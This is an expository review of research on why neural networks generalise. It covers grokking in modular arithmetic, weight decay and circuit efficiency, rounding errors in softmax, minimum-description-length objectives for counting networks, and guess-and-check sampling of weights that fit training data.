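The number of training steps needed to learn the rule rises quickly as the training data shrink. When 25% to 30% of the entries in a table of permutations of five objects were used for training, removing another 1% raised the median by 40% to 50%. The final accuracy was still 100% across a range of data sizes. On the same table, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training method.

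### Why the rule can replace the memorised answers

A network with perfect training accuracy can keep changing because its loss is still above zero. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The usual loss for such tasks, cross-entropy, is the average of −log(probability of the right answer). This loss falls as the network becomes more confident in right answers, which normally requires larger weights. Weight decay counters this growth. In most of Power and colleagues' runs, it shrank each weight by 0.1% per step, enough to halve an unused weight in about 700 steps.

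Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write weight decay as a penalty in the loss:

L(θ) = cross-entropy(θ) + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here θ is the list of weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma and colleagues propose that the network develops two circuits, internal mechanisms that each score the answers. One memorises the training entries and the other computes the rule. Grokking occurs if the rule circuit develops more slowly but reaches the same confidence with smaller weights.

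Their simulation of this idea has 113 possible answers and α = 0.005. To give the right answer a score of 1 and all others 0, the rule circuit needs a weight norm (‖θ‖) of 1 and the memorising circuit needs 2. A score of s multiplies each norm by s^(1/1.2). At a score of 10, the penalties are as follows.

| Circuit | Norm | Cross-entropy on training data | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
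| Memorising | 13.6 | 0.005 | 0.464 | 0.469 |
| Rule | 6.8 | 0.005 | 0.116 | 0.121 |

The memorising circuit and the rule circuit fit the training data equally well, but the memorising circuit incurs four times the penalty. Gradient descent can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the rule circuit and weakening the memorising one.

The memorising circuit need not disappear completely. If the two circuits use separate weights, the network can reach a combined score of 10 with the smallest weights by getting about 8.9 from the rule circuit and 1.1 from the memorising circuit. On a held-out entry, the rule circuit then gives the right answer a score of 8.9 and the memorising circuit gives a wrong answer a score of 1.1, so the network is still correct.

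The delay comes from the starting values. In the simulation, each circuit's strength is the product of two numbers, and the gradient for each number is proportional to the other. The memorising circuit starts at 0 × 1 and the rule circuit at 0 × 0.005. The first number therefore grows 200 times faster in the memorising circuit, and the second number, which multiplies it, is also 200 times larger, so the memorising circuit initially gains strength 40,000 times faster. The rule circuit started to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. When Varma and colleagues made the rule circuit less efficient than the memorising circuit, the rule circuit never grew. When they let both circuits develop at the same speed, the delay vanished.

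The simulation contains the rule from the start, as a list of right answers. It shows how training can select the rule once a network has some trace of it, but not how a network comes to compute it. Weight decay also favours small weights whether or not the rule is correct, so it would favour a wrong rule that fitted the data with smaller weights than the right one.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a trained network computes after grokking. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. They plotted runs from five seeds, and in all five the network memorised the training pairs early and generalised after around 10,000 epochs.

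These networks represent numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn takes care of the wrapping. Up to the strength of each wave, the score for a candidate answer c is

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the best wrong answers would score cos(2π/113) = 0.998, barely less than the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five waves are equally strong, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers score only 2.59.

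To test this description, the researchers removed parts of the network's output. Keeping only the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, and removing them reduced performance to chance. Anyone can check that the formula gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs.

The circuit also develops more gradually than test accuracy improves. The network memorised until about epoch 1,400. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation circuit grew while the test loss stayed flat. Test accuracy rose only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

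Multiplication works in a similar way, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), because networks turn it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3²⁺³ = 3⁵, which equals 5. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings lead to different circuits, even for addition.

### Too few examples, and the rule is lost again

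If circuit efficiency explains grokking, the amount of data should determine which circuit the network ends up with. The rule needs the same weight norm however many examples there are, but memorising needs more with each new example. There should therefore be a critical data size below which memorising needs a smaller norm than the rule.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much of the addition table that these networks relied almost entirely on the rotation circuit. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, while the others did not.

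They also took networks that were perfect on the whole table and continued training them on a small part of it. Test accuracy fell, in some cases to nearly zero, although training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. As they had predicted, the amount of data below which it happened hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay, because stronger weight decay increases the penalties on memorising and on the rule by the same factor.

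Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Among 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with test accuracy clearly between failure and success. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before reaching 100%. One run with 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%.

However, the critical size depends on the network's starting weights as well as the task. Networks that started from the rule ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues also compared the two starting points on small datasets. Starting from the rule always led to a lower training loss, so training from random weights had missed a better solution.

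### Rounding errors can stop the learning

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues did not use it in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent may also favour more efficient circuits. But Nanda and colleagues' networks never learned modular addition without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a restraint on training that discourages overfitting).

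Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced failures of this kind to rounding. Let m be the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the combined score of the others. The right answer's probability is then

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Training programs commonly store numbers to about seven significant digits. Once m exceeds about 16.6, e⁻ᵐ is too small to change the 1 in this formula, so the computed probability is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The gradient for the right answer's score is then also 0, and learning stops. Margins grow this large because, after memorising, gradient descent mostly scales up the existing weights, which makes the network more confident without changing its answers.

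When Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that avoids these errors, networks learned addition modulo 113 from 40% of the table without weight decay. When they removed the part of each training step that only scales the weights, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on modular subtraction within 400 steps, without memorising first. The long delay is therefore partly a side effect of the usual training method.

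The weights grew substantially while the networks without weight decay learned the rule. This counts against the proposal by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, that networks generalise only when the total size of their weights is within a certain range. Still, they used their theory to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks, so the size of the weights seems to affect the delay between memorising and generalising. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in other kinds of model, including linear regression, so a complete explanation cannot depend on circuits that only neural networks have.

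*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rewrote the calculation so that it never adds the tiny number to 1. With weight decay, average test accuracy on addition modulo 31 rose from 94% to 100% over five seeds. The effect was larger for a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, where test accuracy with the standard calculation reached 61% and then fell to 23% around step 1,250. It fell because Adam's running estimate of each gradient's usual size shrank while rounding held the gradients near zero, so Adam took a huge step when some gradients returned. The corrected version had no such fall, but it reached only 85%, so rounding was not the only obstacle.

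### The same amount of data can give opposite results

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, reproduced grokking for addition modulo 97 by training on a random half of the table. They then changed only how they split the table, always keeping a + b and b + a together in either the training data or the test data. Test accuracy remained low over ten seeds.

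With a random split, a network that has learned to ignore the order of the two numbers can answer about half of the held-out entries from memory. The symmetric split removes this advantage. It also leaves fewer distinct sums in the training data, about 2,377 of the 4,753, compared with about 3,540 for a random half.

The smaller number of distinct sums may not fully explain the failure. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of a larger table, which also covered only about half of the distinct sums, and their networks learned the rule. But their networks and table were different, and a run that ended with low accuracy might have improved with more training.

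Network size affects whether there is a delay. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, with ten seeds per size. Small models learned the rule without memorising first, even when they had enough capacity to memorise. Larger models memorised faster, so memorising came first. For the moduli 197 and 199, no size showed a delay in all ten seeds. A missing delay means that training and test accuracy rose together, not that the model failed to learn the rule.

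Success also depends on the seed, more in some experiments than in others. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), 12 of 13 runs succeeded on SCAN, which requires turning commands into sequences of actions, and 15 of 16 succeeded on a bracket-matching task. These runs used several learning rates, so the counts do not give a success rate for any one setting. In *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026), six transformers had to infer a pattern from examples in their input. Two succeeded after a sudden improvement, one partly learned the task, and three learned nothing in 50,000 steps. The Wilson interval for this success rate is 10% to 70%.

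### When more training does not help or makes things worse

Power and colleagues trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and none generalised, even with 95% of the table as training data. They stopped those runs after 100,000 steps, about when the division network had only begun to improve, so more training might have helped. But for large parities with bell-curve starting weights, Abbe and colleagues' theorem rules out success within any realistic number of extra steps.

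A network that reaches perfect training accuracy but lower test accuracy does not always go on to grok. In one setting in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026), training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy peaked at 91.2% and did not rise late in training.

A network that has generalised can still get worse, even when the data stays the same. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) describes five runs in which test accuracy had stayed at 95% or higher over several checks. Between steps 16,000 and 18,100, training and test accuracy both fell below 90%. The researchers chose these runs to study the collapse, so the runs do not show how common it is.

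### Held-out entries are not a new kind of input

A network that gets every entry of a modular-arithmetic table right computes the rule exactly, just as a network that gets all 512 patterns right computes the Game of Life. But many experiments count a run as successful at a lower score. Power and colleagues measured the time to generalise as the time until test accuracy first reached 99%, which still allows up to 46 errors among the 4,656 held-out entries of the division table. Song and Ye required 98%.

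The table also contains no new kinds of input. A network for addition modulo 97 has one symbol for each of the 97 numbers and cannot receive a larger number or a different modulus. Zhao and colleagues used a harder test for their addition models, with numbers longer than any in the training data.

Leaving one number out of the training data entirely would be a harder test, even within the table. Suppose the training data for addition modulo 97 omitted all 193 entries in which 5 is an input. The weights that represent 5 as an input would receive no gradient from the examples, and weight decay would only shrink them towards zero, so the network could not learn where 5 belongs on the circle, however long training lasted.

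Evidence from language models is much weaker than evidence from arithmetic. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed, and that the effect generally weakens as datasets grow. Varma and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Predicting text requires many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which probably differ widely in how large their weights must be and how quickly they are learned. Even if weight decay selected among them, test accuracy might not jump at any single moment.

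*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless presents grokking as relevant to language models, because high-quality human text is running out and longer training might partly make up for the shortage. Judging by the small experiments, the amount of training needed would be a serious obstacle. With Power and colleagues' usual batch size of 512, a million steps on half of the division table amount to about 110,000 passes through the training data.

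## Does the training objective favour the correct network?

Training tries to minimise an objective, which is the loss plus any penalty on the weights. If a wrong network scores better on the objective than the correct one, the objective is at fault, because even a perfect search would end at a wrong network. Training can also fail to find the correct network when that network has the best score, which is a failure of search. Springer and Kenyon's unsuccessful Game of Life runs were failures of search, because no wrong rule could fit their boards as well as the right one.

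To diagnose failures on other tasks, researchers need a correct network whose score they can compare with a trained network's. They can also start training from exactly the correct network, without the noise that Blazek and Lin or Nye and Saxe added, and see whether training changes it. Small artificial languages suit both tests because researchers can build perfect networks for them by hand.

### A network that counts

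The language aⁿbⁿ consists of strings with some a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab and aaabbb. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, generated such strings at random, at each step adding another "a" with probability 0.7 or stopping the a's with probability 0.3. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. Once the first "b" appears, the rest of the string is certain, so a network that has counted the a's can predict it perfectly.

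Lan and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one symbol to the next. Each part of its memory changes according to

c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g

where f and i, called gates, lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. To count exactly, both gates must equal 1, and g must be +1 for an "a" and −1 for a "b". The gates are sigmoid functions, which only approach 1, so Lan and colleagues built a network with gate weights of 127 to make the difference negligible. Its memory holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, and it gives the right probabilities for every n. If f were 0.99 instead, the network would lose 1% of its count at every step.

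They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best LSTM had trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73, it began to accept strings with one "b" too few, because its counter was slightly inaccurate.

Fixing this error would barely lower the loss, because the probability that a string has at least 73 a's is 0.7⁷³, or about 1 in 200 billion. Even with unlimited data from the same source, a network that fails on all these strings would have practically the same average loss as the correct one.

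### How a sample can favour the wrong probabilities

With limited data, the correct network can even have a higher loss than a wrong one. Suppose that the true chance of another "a" is 0.7, but that the training strings continue in only 60% of cases. The average losses per choice are then:

- network that predicts 0.7: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.6956
- network that predicts 0.6: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.6730

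On the training strings, the true network's loss is 0.0226 nats higher than the other network's (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural, and equals 1.44 bits). On new strings, the true network has the lower loss, at 0.6109 nats compared with 0.6325. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that the true distribution gives the lowest average loss in the long run, and that the excess loss for any other distribution is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

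Training that starts at the true network will therefore move away from it. The slope of the loss with respect to the network's score for "another a" is the predicted probability minus the observed share, here 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Because the slope is positive, the first step lowers that score.

A gap of ten percentage points would be very unusual in a large sample. Lan and colleagues' 950 training strings contain roughly 3,200 such choices, so the observed share would typically differ from 0.7 by less than one point. The true network's expected disadvantage is then about 0.00016 nats per choice, or half a nat in total. If the network can fit a separate probability at each position in the string, the disadvantage grows by about half a nat per position. A network that uses 0.71 instead of 0.70 has slightly wrong probabilities but can still count correctly.

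### Bits for the network plus bits for the data

Lan and colleagues propose replacing the usual objective with the minimum description length. This objective adds the bits needed to describe the network to the bits needed to describe the data with the network's help. The second term is the ordinary loss, measured in bits and summed over the data. A network that fits quirks of the sample has a lower loss, but it usually needs more units or more precise weights, which take more bits to describe.

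Their encoding writes each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign. It writes the numerator and denominator in binary, each preceded by as many ones as it has digits and then a zero. The weight 0.4, or 2/5, takes 13 bits, whereas 0.4001, or 4001/10000, takes 55. The usual penalties hardly distinguish these two weights, because L1 adds up the sizes of the weights and L2 adds up their squares. But both penalise the weight 127 heavily, although it takes only about 19 bits.

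The same property makes description length hard to use with gradient descent. Moving a weight from 0.4 to 0.4001 adds 42 bits, and moving it slightly further may remove most of them again. Because the length jumps up and down, its slope is not useful for choosing the next step.

Lan and colleagues compared the lowest training scores near the hand-built network with those near the best trained network. The L1 and L2 results in the table are for a penalty strength of 1.

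| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Loss + L1 | 2,480 | 163 |
| Loss + L2 | 372,000 | 420 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Another network, trained without early stopping or a penalty, reached a loss of 0.357, slightly below the hand-built network's, which is a small failure of the objective. The L1 and L2 scores mostly reflect the hand-built network's large weights, since even the weakest penalty tested was far larger than the loss.

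Lan and colleagues also found that the hand-built network had the shortest description among its neighbours. But they examined only changes along two random directions, and nearly all such changes turn simple weights into complicated fractions, so a wrong network with equally simple weights would probably pass this test too. The comparison with the trained network is more informative, but nobody had tried to simplify that network's weights.

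### Training that starts at a perfect network

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six languages and started training from correct networks. Besides aⁿbⁿ, they used aⁿbⁿcⁿ, balanced brackets of one kind (Dyck-1) or two kinds (Dyck-2), nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". They counted a network as perfect only if all its probabilities matched those of the grammar.

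Their main method was genetic search, which changes networks at random and keeps those with better scores. In the version closest to ordinary training, every network started as a copy of the correct one, and only the weights could change. The table shows how far the final test loss was above the lowest possible value. In runs without a penalty, description length was still capped at three times that of the correct network.

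| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Dyck-2 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Nested sums | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| English fragment | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

Description length did much better on the last three languages, but L2 did equally well on the first two.

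Gradient descent needs smooth activation functions, and Abudy and colleagues had correct networks with such functions for only three languages. They could not use description length as an objective with gradient descent, so these runs test only the usual objectives.

| Language | Before training | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
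| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 1.0% |

The test loss rose in all nine runs, by between 0.1 and 4.2 percentage points. The Dyck-1 network was already 0.8% above the optimum, so that run did not start at an exact solution.

### Did the networks stop counting?

Without a penalty, training loss fell while test loss rose, as the sampling argument predicts. For aⁿbⁿ, a small adjustment to the network's probability of another "a" could explain the whole change. If the training set had 500 strings, the batch size in Abudy and colleagues' settings, then about 72% of the choices in it were for another "a", based on the correct network's training loss. Raising the network's probability from 0.70 to 0.72 would save 2.6 bits on the training data and put the test loss about 0.2% above the optimum. Gradient descent saved 2.9 bits and ended 0.2% above the optimum, so the network may have counted as well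 as before.

The test loss can also miss a real failure. Abudy and colleagues tested strings with more than a thousand a's but weighted each string by its probability, so a network that stopped counting correctly at n = 73 would score almost the same as a perfect one. Accuracy at each length, which Lan and colleagues measured, would show whether the networks still counted correctly.

The L1 and L2 runs need a different explanation, because in five of the six the training loss rose as well. The penalty must have pulled the weights away from values that fitted the data better. These runs used one seed and one penalty strength, and they were probably too short to show where training would end. At their learning rate of 0.0001, 1,000 steps of Adam usually shift a weight by no more than 0.1. For aⁿbⁿ, the sum of squared weights fell only from 719 to 708 under L2, about what shifts of that size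 would produce.

### Description length can also prefer a wrong network

For Dyck-2, the network with the lowest total description length that Abudy and colleagues found was flawed, with a test loss 2.0% above the optimum. Once their genetic search could add and remove units, it replaced the correct 579-bit network with this one, which took 327 bits and needed nine more bits for the training data. The total was also lower than for a correct 490-bit network from the search that changed only weights. An even shorter correct network may exist. The English network they selected in the same way gave zero probability to a valid next symbol.

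The choice of starting networks also favoured description length. For four of the six languages, the correct network came from an earlier genetic search that had also used description length, so its description was already short. According to the abstract, description length selects perfect solutions "independently of the optimization algorithm", but the experiments with that objective used only genetic search.

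### When the right answer is certain

In parity and the Game of Life, the rule determines every answer. A network that computes it can reach zero error on any sample, so the sampling argument does not apply. Weight penalties can still pull training away from the rule. Suppose that the rule is y = x, the inputs are +1 and −1, and the network has a single weight w. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the objective is

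(w − 1)² + λw²

and its minimum is at w = 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.1, w ends at 0.91, so every output is 9% too small, although its sign is right.

An LSTM that counts is more vulnerable to an L2 penalty. At a gate weight of 127, the slope of the sigmoid is about 10⁻⁵⁵, so the data have practically no influence on that weight, while the penalty keeps shrinking it. The shrinking would slow down only once the gates lost enough of the count to cause errors on the short training strings. In grokking, weight decay instead favours the rule, because the rule needs smaller weights than memorising does. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) reports that the gates of normally trained LSTMs rarely get close enough to their limits to count exactly.

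Exact counting doesn't always need large weights. *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) analyses a single ReLU unit that reads brackets. Its value h becomes max(0, a + Uh) after an opening bracket and max(0, b + Uh) after a closing one. The paper proves that the unit counts exactly if and only if a is positive, b = −a and U = 1. With U = 0.9, for example, h could never exceed 10a, and the unit would miscount deeply nested brackets.

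None of their trained networks met these conditions exactly, and in the most common set-ups the correct weights were not at the minimum of the loss. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) found that networks with a single linear unit also generally failed to meet the conditions for exact counting. *What Really Counts* (El-Naggar, 2024), a doctoral thesis, reports that networks which started from correct weights unlearned them during training.

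Chance cannot explain this result, because the string itself determines whether its brackets are balanced. A likely reason is that, as in the grokking experiments, the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in right answers. Weights that make it more confident on common, short strings can therefore have a lower loss than weights that count exactly. So even when the answers are certain, the correct rule is guaranteed the lowest possible loss only if the network can give those answers a probability of exactly 1. El-Naggar improved performance by adding a ready-made counter to the network.

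### A better objective that training fails to minimise

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025), which cites Abudy and colleagues' work, constructs a description length that gradient descent can lower. The paper replaces each weight with a bell curve of possible values. A weight takes few bits to describe if its curve is wide, because its exact value then matters little, or if the weight is close to a value that many other weights share. Small changes to the curves change the description length smoothly, so it has a slope that gradient descent can follow.

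They tested it on parity with a 42-layer transformer, training on sequences of up to 20 bits and testing on sequences of 21 to 40 bits. For comparison, they converted a short parity program directly into weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss only | – | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
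| From the program | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three networks were perfect on the training data. The network from the program had a description more than 3,000 times shorter than the one that training found from random weights, so the objective strongly favoured the rule, but the search failed to find it. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made the result worse, with 49.6% accuracy on longer sequences, about the same as guessing.

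Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller network that only had to copy four bits. Training from random weights failed to find a short description there too. The shared values had merged into one broad cluster, whereas the hand-built solution used several narrow ones, which give each weight a much shorter description.

According to the theorems in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026), predictions converge on the truth as the data grow if the search always comes within a fixed number of bits of the objective's minimum and the objective gives the model's own description at least full weight. Coming within a fixed percentage of the minimum is not enough.

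Measuring the description length of a trained network is difficult too. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) analyses a method that encodes each example using a network trained on the earlier ones, which avoids writing out the weights. The number of extra bits this takes is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. That length depends on which weights the training method tends to produce, so a hand-built network that training almost never reaches could have a very long description by this measure.

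Even a perfect search for the shortest description would not guarantee perfect generalisation. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) bounds the error for data without noise, using the fact that at most 2ᵏ rules have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs fits m random examples with probability 0.99ᵐ. If the true rule takes 140 bits, about 10,000 examples make it 95% certain that the shortest rule that fits them is wrong on less than 1% of inputs from the same source. That rule could still be wrong on every input of a kind absent from the training data.

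## Are generalising solutions rare among all the weights that fit the data?

Shaw and colleagues' objective strongly favoured a network built from a short parity program, but training from random weights did not produce a similar one. Training may miss such networks because very few of the weights that fit the data compute the rule. To measure what fraction do, researchers need to sample weights that fit the data without using gradient descent to find them.

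Guess and check takes a random sample of all the weights that fit the training data. A program draws every weight at random and tests the resulting network on the training data. If the network gets any example wrong, the program discards it and draws again. The share of the remaining networks that generalise well is an estimate of how common good solutions are among all the weights that fit.

According to the volume hypothesis, generalising solutions fill most of the region of weight space that fits the training data. Gradient descent would then need no bias towards them, because almost any method that fits the data would usually find one.

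### How examples raise the rule's share

Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute the function f, and let P(fit) be the probability that they fit the training data. If f fits the data, its share of the fitting weights is

P(f | fit) = P(f) / P(fit)

Suppose that random weights compute the rule with probability 1%, and otherwise compute a random function, whose answers are like coin flips. A random function gets ten yes/no examples right with probability 1/1,024. The rule's share of the fitting weights is therefore

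0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,024) = 91%

Suppose one draw of the weights in a million computes the rule, and each new example eliminates about half of the random functions that still fit. The rule then accounts for 0.1% of the draws that fit after ten examples and 51% after 20. A rule can therefore be extremely rare among all weights and still be common among those that fit.

The result depends on how often random weights produce each function. If all 65,536 yes/no functions of four bits were equally likely, parity would account for 1 in 64 of the weights that fit ten examples, as in the earlier count. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains that earlier studies found some functions to be many orders of magnitude more likely than others in real networks, and that the likely ones tend to be simple. The paper regards the volume hypothesis as a consequence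 of this simplicity bias. If so, the hypothesis should hold for rules that are simple for a given network design, but it may fail for others.

Guess and check needs 1/P(fit) draws on average to find one network that fits the data. With random functions and 32 examples, it would need 4.3 billion draws. Networks with a suitable bias need fewer, but the number still rises so quickly as examples are added that researchers have used the method only on very small training sets.

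### Random image classifiers

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis after testing guess and check on images. The task was to tell two classes apart, such as two handwritten digits, using 2 to 32 training images. The researchers used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1.

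Chiang and colleagues report that a network of this size could classify every training image correctly while misclassifying 10,000 test images. But the networks they found by guess and check did much better than linear models, and they describe these networks' test accuracy as "comparable to" that of networks trained by gradient descent.

For that comparison, Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks into bins by training loss and compared the two methods only within each bin. Even among networks that classify every training image correctly, those with wider margins have a lower loss. They acknowledge that gradient descent would do "much much better" without the bins, because most networks from guess and check have a higher loss.

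Binning networks by margin therefore removes part of the effect that the experiment was meant to measure. If gradient descent generalises better because it finds wider margins, a comparison at equal margins will hide that advantage. It tests only whether the method of finding a network matters among networks with the same margin.

Chiang and colleagues also tried methods that search step by step without gradients, including one that changes a single weight at a time. These methods could handle more training images and generalised about as well as gradient descent. But because each search gradually improves on a starting point, it does not sample the fitting weights evenly, and the researchers accept that this experiment does not directly support the volume hypothesis.

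### Better starting weights change the result

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similar results to the starting weights. They repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 LeNets that fit the images for each method and each way of drawing the weights.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
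| Gradient descent, weights starting between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Standard starting weights are smaller in layers where each unit has more inputs. Weights between −1 and 1 are far too large for this network and produce very large output scores. The loss is then close to zero as soon as every training image is on the right side of the boundary, so the gradients almost vanish and training practically stops, often with narrow margins.

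The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights in one layer doubles every output score, so the same class still scores highest. Chiang and colleagues had therefore compared ordinary random networks with unusually poor gradient-trained ones.

Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guess and check, which already classified every training image correctly. Further training still improved the test accuracy of almost all of them, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from ordinary random weights. So gradient descent does more than find the nearest set of weights that fits the training data.

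Peleg and Hein conclude that the solutions gradient descent finds fill only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the data. Their results suggest that the network's design could still contribute a lot to generalisation, because a typical random set of weights that fit the training data told 0s from 7s with 82.8% test accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Does width help random networks?

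Chiang and colleagues had also found that wider random networks generalised better at the same loss. Whether this is true depends on how the loss is scaled, because multiplying the weights of any ReLU network that fits the data by a large number can make its loss arbitrarily small. Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the network's output by the size of the weights in each layer. Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by the steepest rate at which it changed with the input on any training or test image, which gives an estimate of how far an image must change before the network changes its answer.

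Wider random networks looked better than narrower ones at equal loss on the first scale, but worse on Peleg and Hein's scale. Without grouping networks by loss, the average accuracy of random networks hardly changed with width, while that of gradient-trained networks improved. The chance that a random network fitted the data also did not change with width. The benefit of width therefore came from gradient descent, at least on these small training sets.

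Adding layers, by contrast, made random networks less accurate, and fewer of them fitted the data. The accuracy of gradient-trained networks either stayed the same or also fell. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the design of deep networks, but they do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

### A two-by-two table

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied guess and check in matrix factorisation, where a model represents an unknown table of numbers as a product of smaller tables and tries to recover the whole table from limited measurements. The width is the inner size of the product, and the depth is the number of tables multiplied together. They proved that guess and check generalises better as depth increases but worse as width increases, and that it generalises worse than gradient descent in wide factorisations.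 The results cover products with and without a non-linear activation function, but not neural networks in general.

A small example suggests why width can hurt. Suppose that three entries of a two-by-two table are known:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | ? |

In a model of width 1, each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The second row must then be three times the first, so every setting of the weights that fits the three known entries makes the missing entry 6. At width 2, each entry is a sum of two such products, and the missing entry can take any value. At a very large width, each entry is a sum of many random products. The four entries then behave almost like independent draws from a bell curve, so fitting three of them gives almost no information about the fourth.

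Depth has the opposite effect. When many random two-by-two tables are multiplied together, the product usually stretches one direction far more than the other, which makes its rows nearly multiples of each other. Most deep random products that fit the three known entries therefore have a fourth entry close to 6. This helps only if the rows of the true table are also nearly multiples of each other. If the missing entry is really 10, depth makes the right answer less likely.

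Results on depth have been just as mixed. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) used a small network to separate points on intertwined spirals.

In that study, networks with very high test accuracy made up most of the volume of weight space with zero training error, and their test accuracy rose with network depth.

### Counting networks with a guided random walk

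The spiral study avoided the computation that guess and check requires by using the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. Pakman and colleagues applied a faster version to image classifiers with ten classes and up to 600 training images. They wanted to resolve a conflict between Peleg and Hein's results and those of Yang and colleagues, who had used another method from physics on much larger training sets. Yang and colleagues found that, in many models, typical networks that fit the training data generalised at least as well as gradient-trained ones, although in one example their advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

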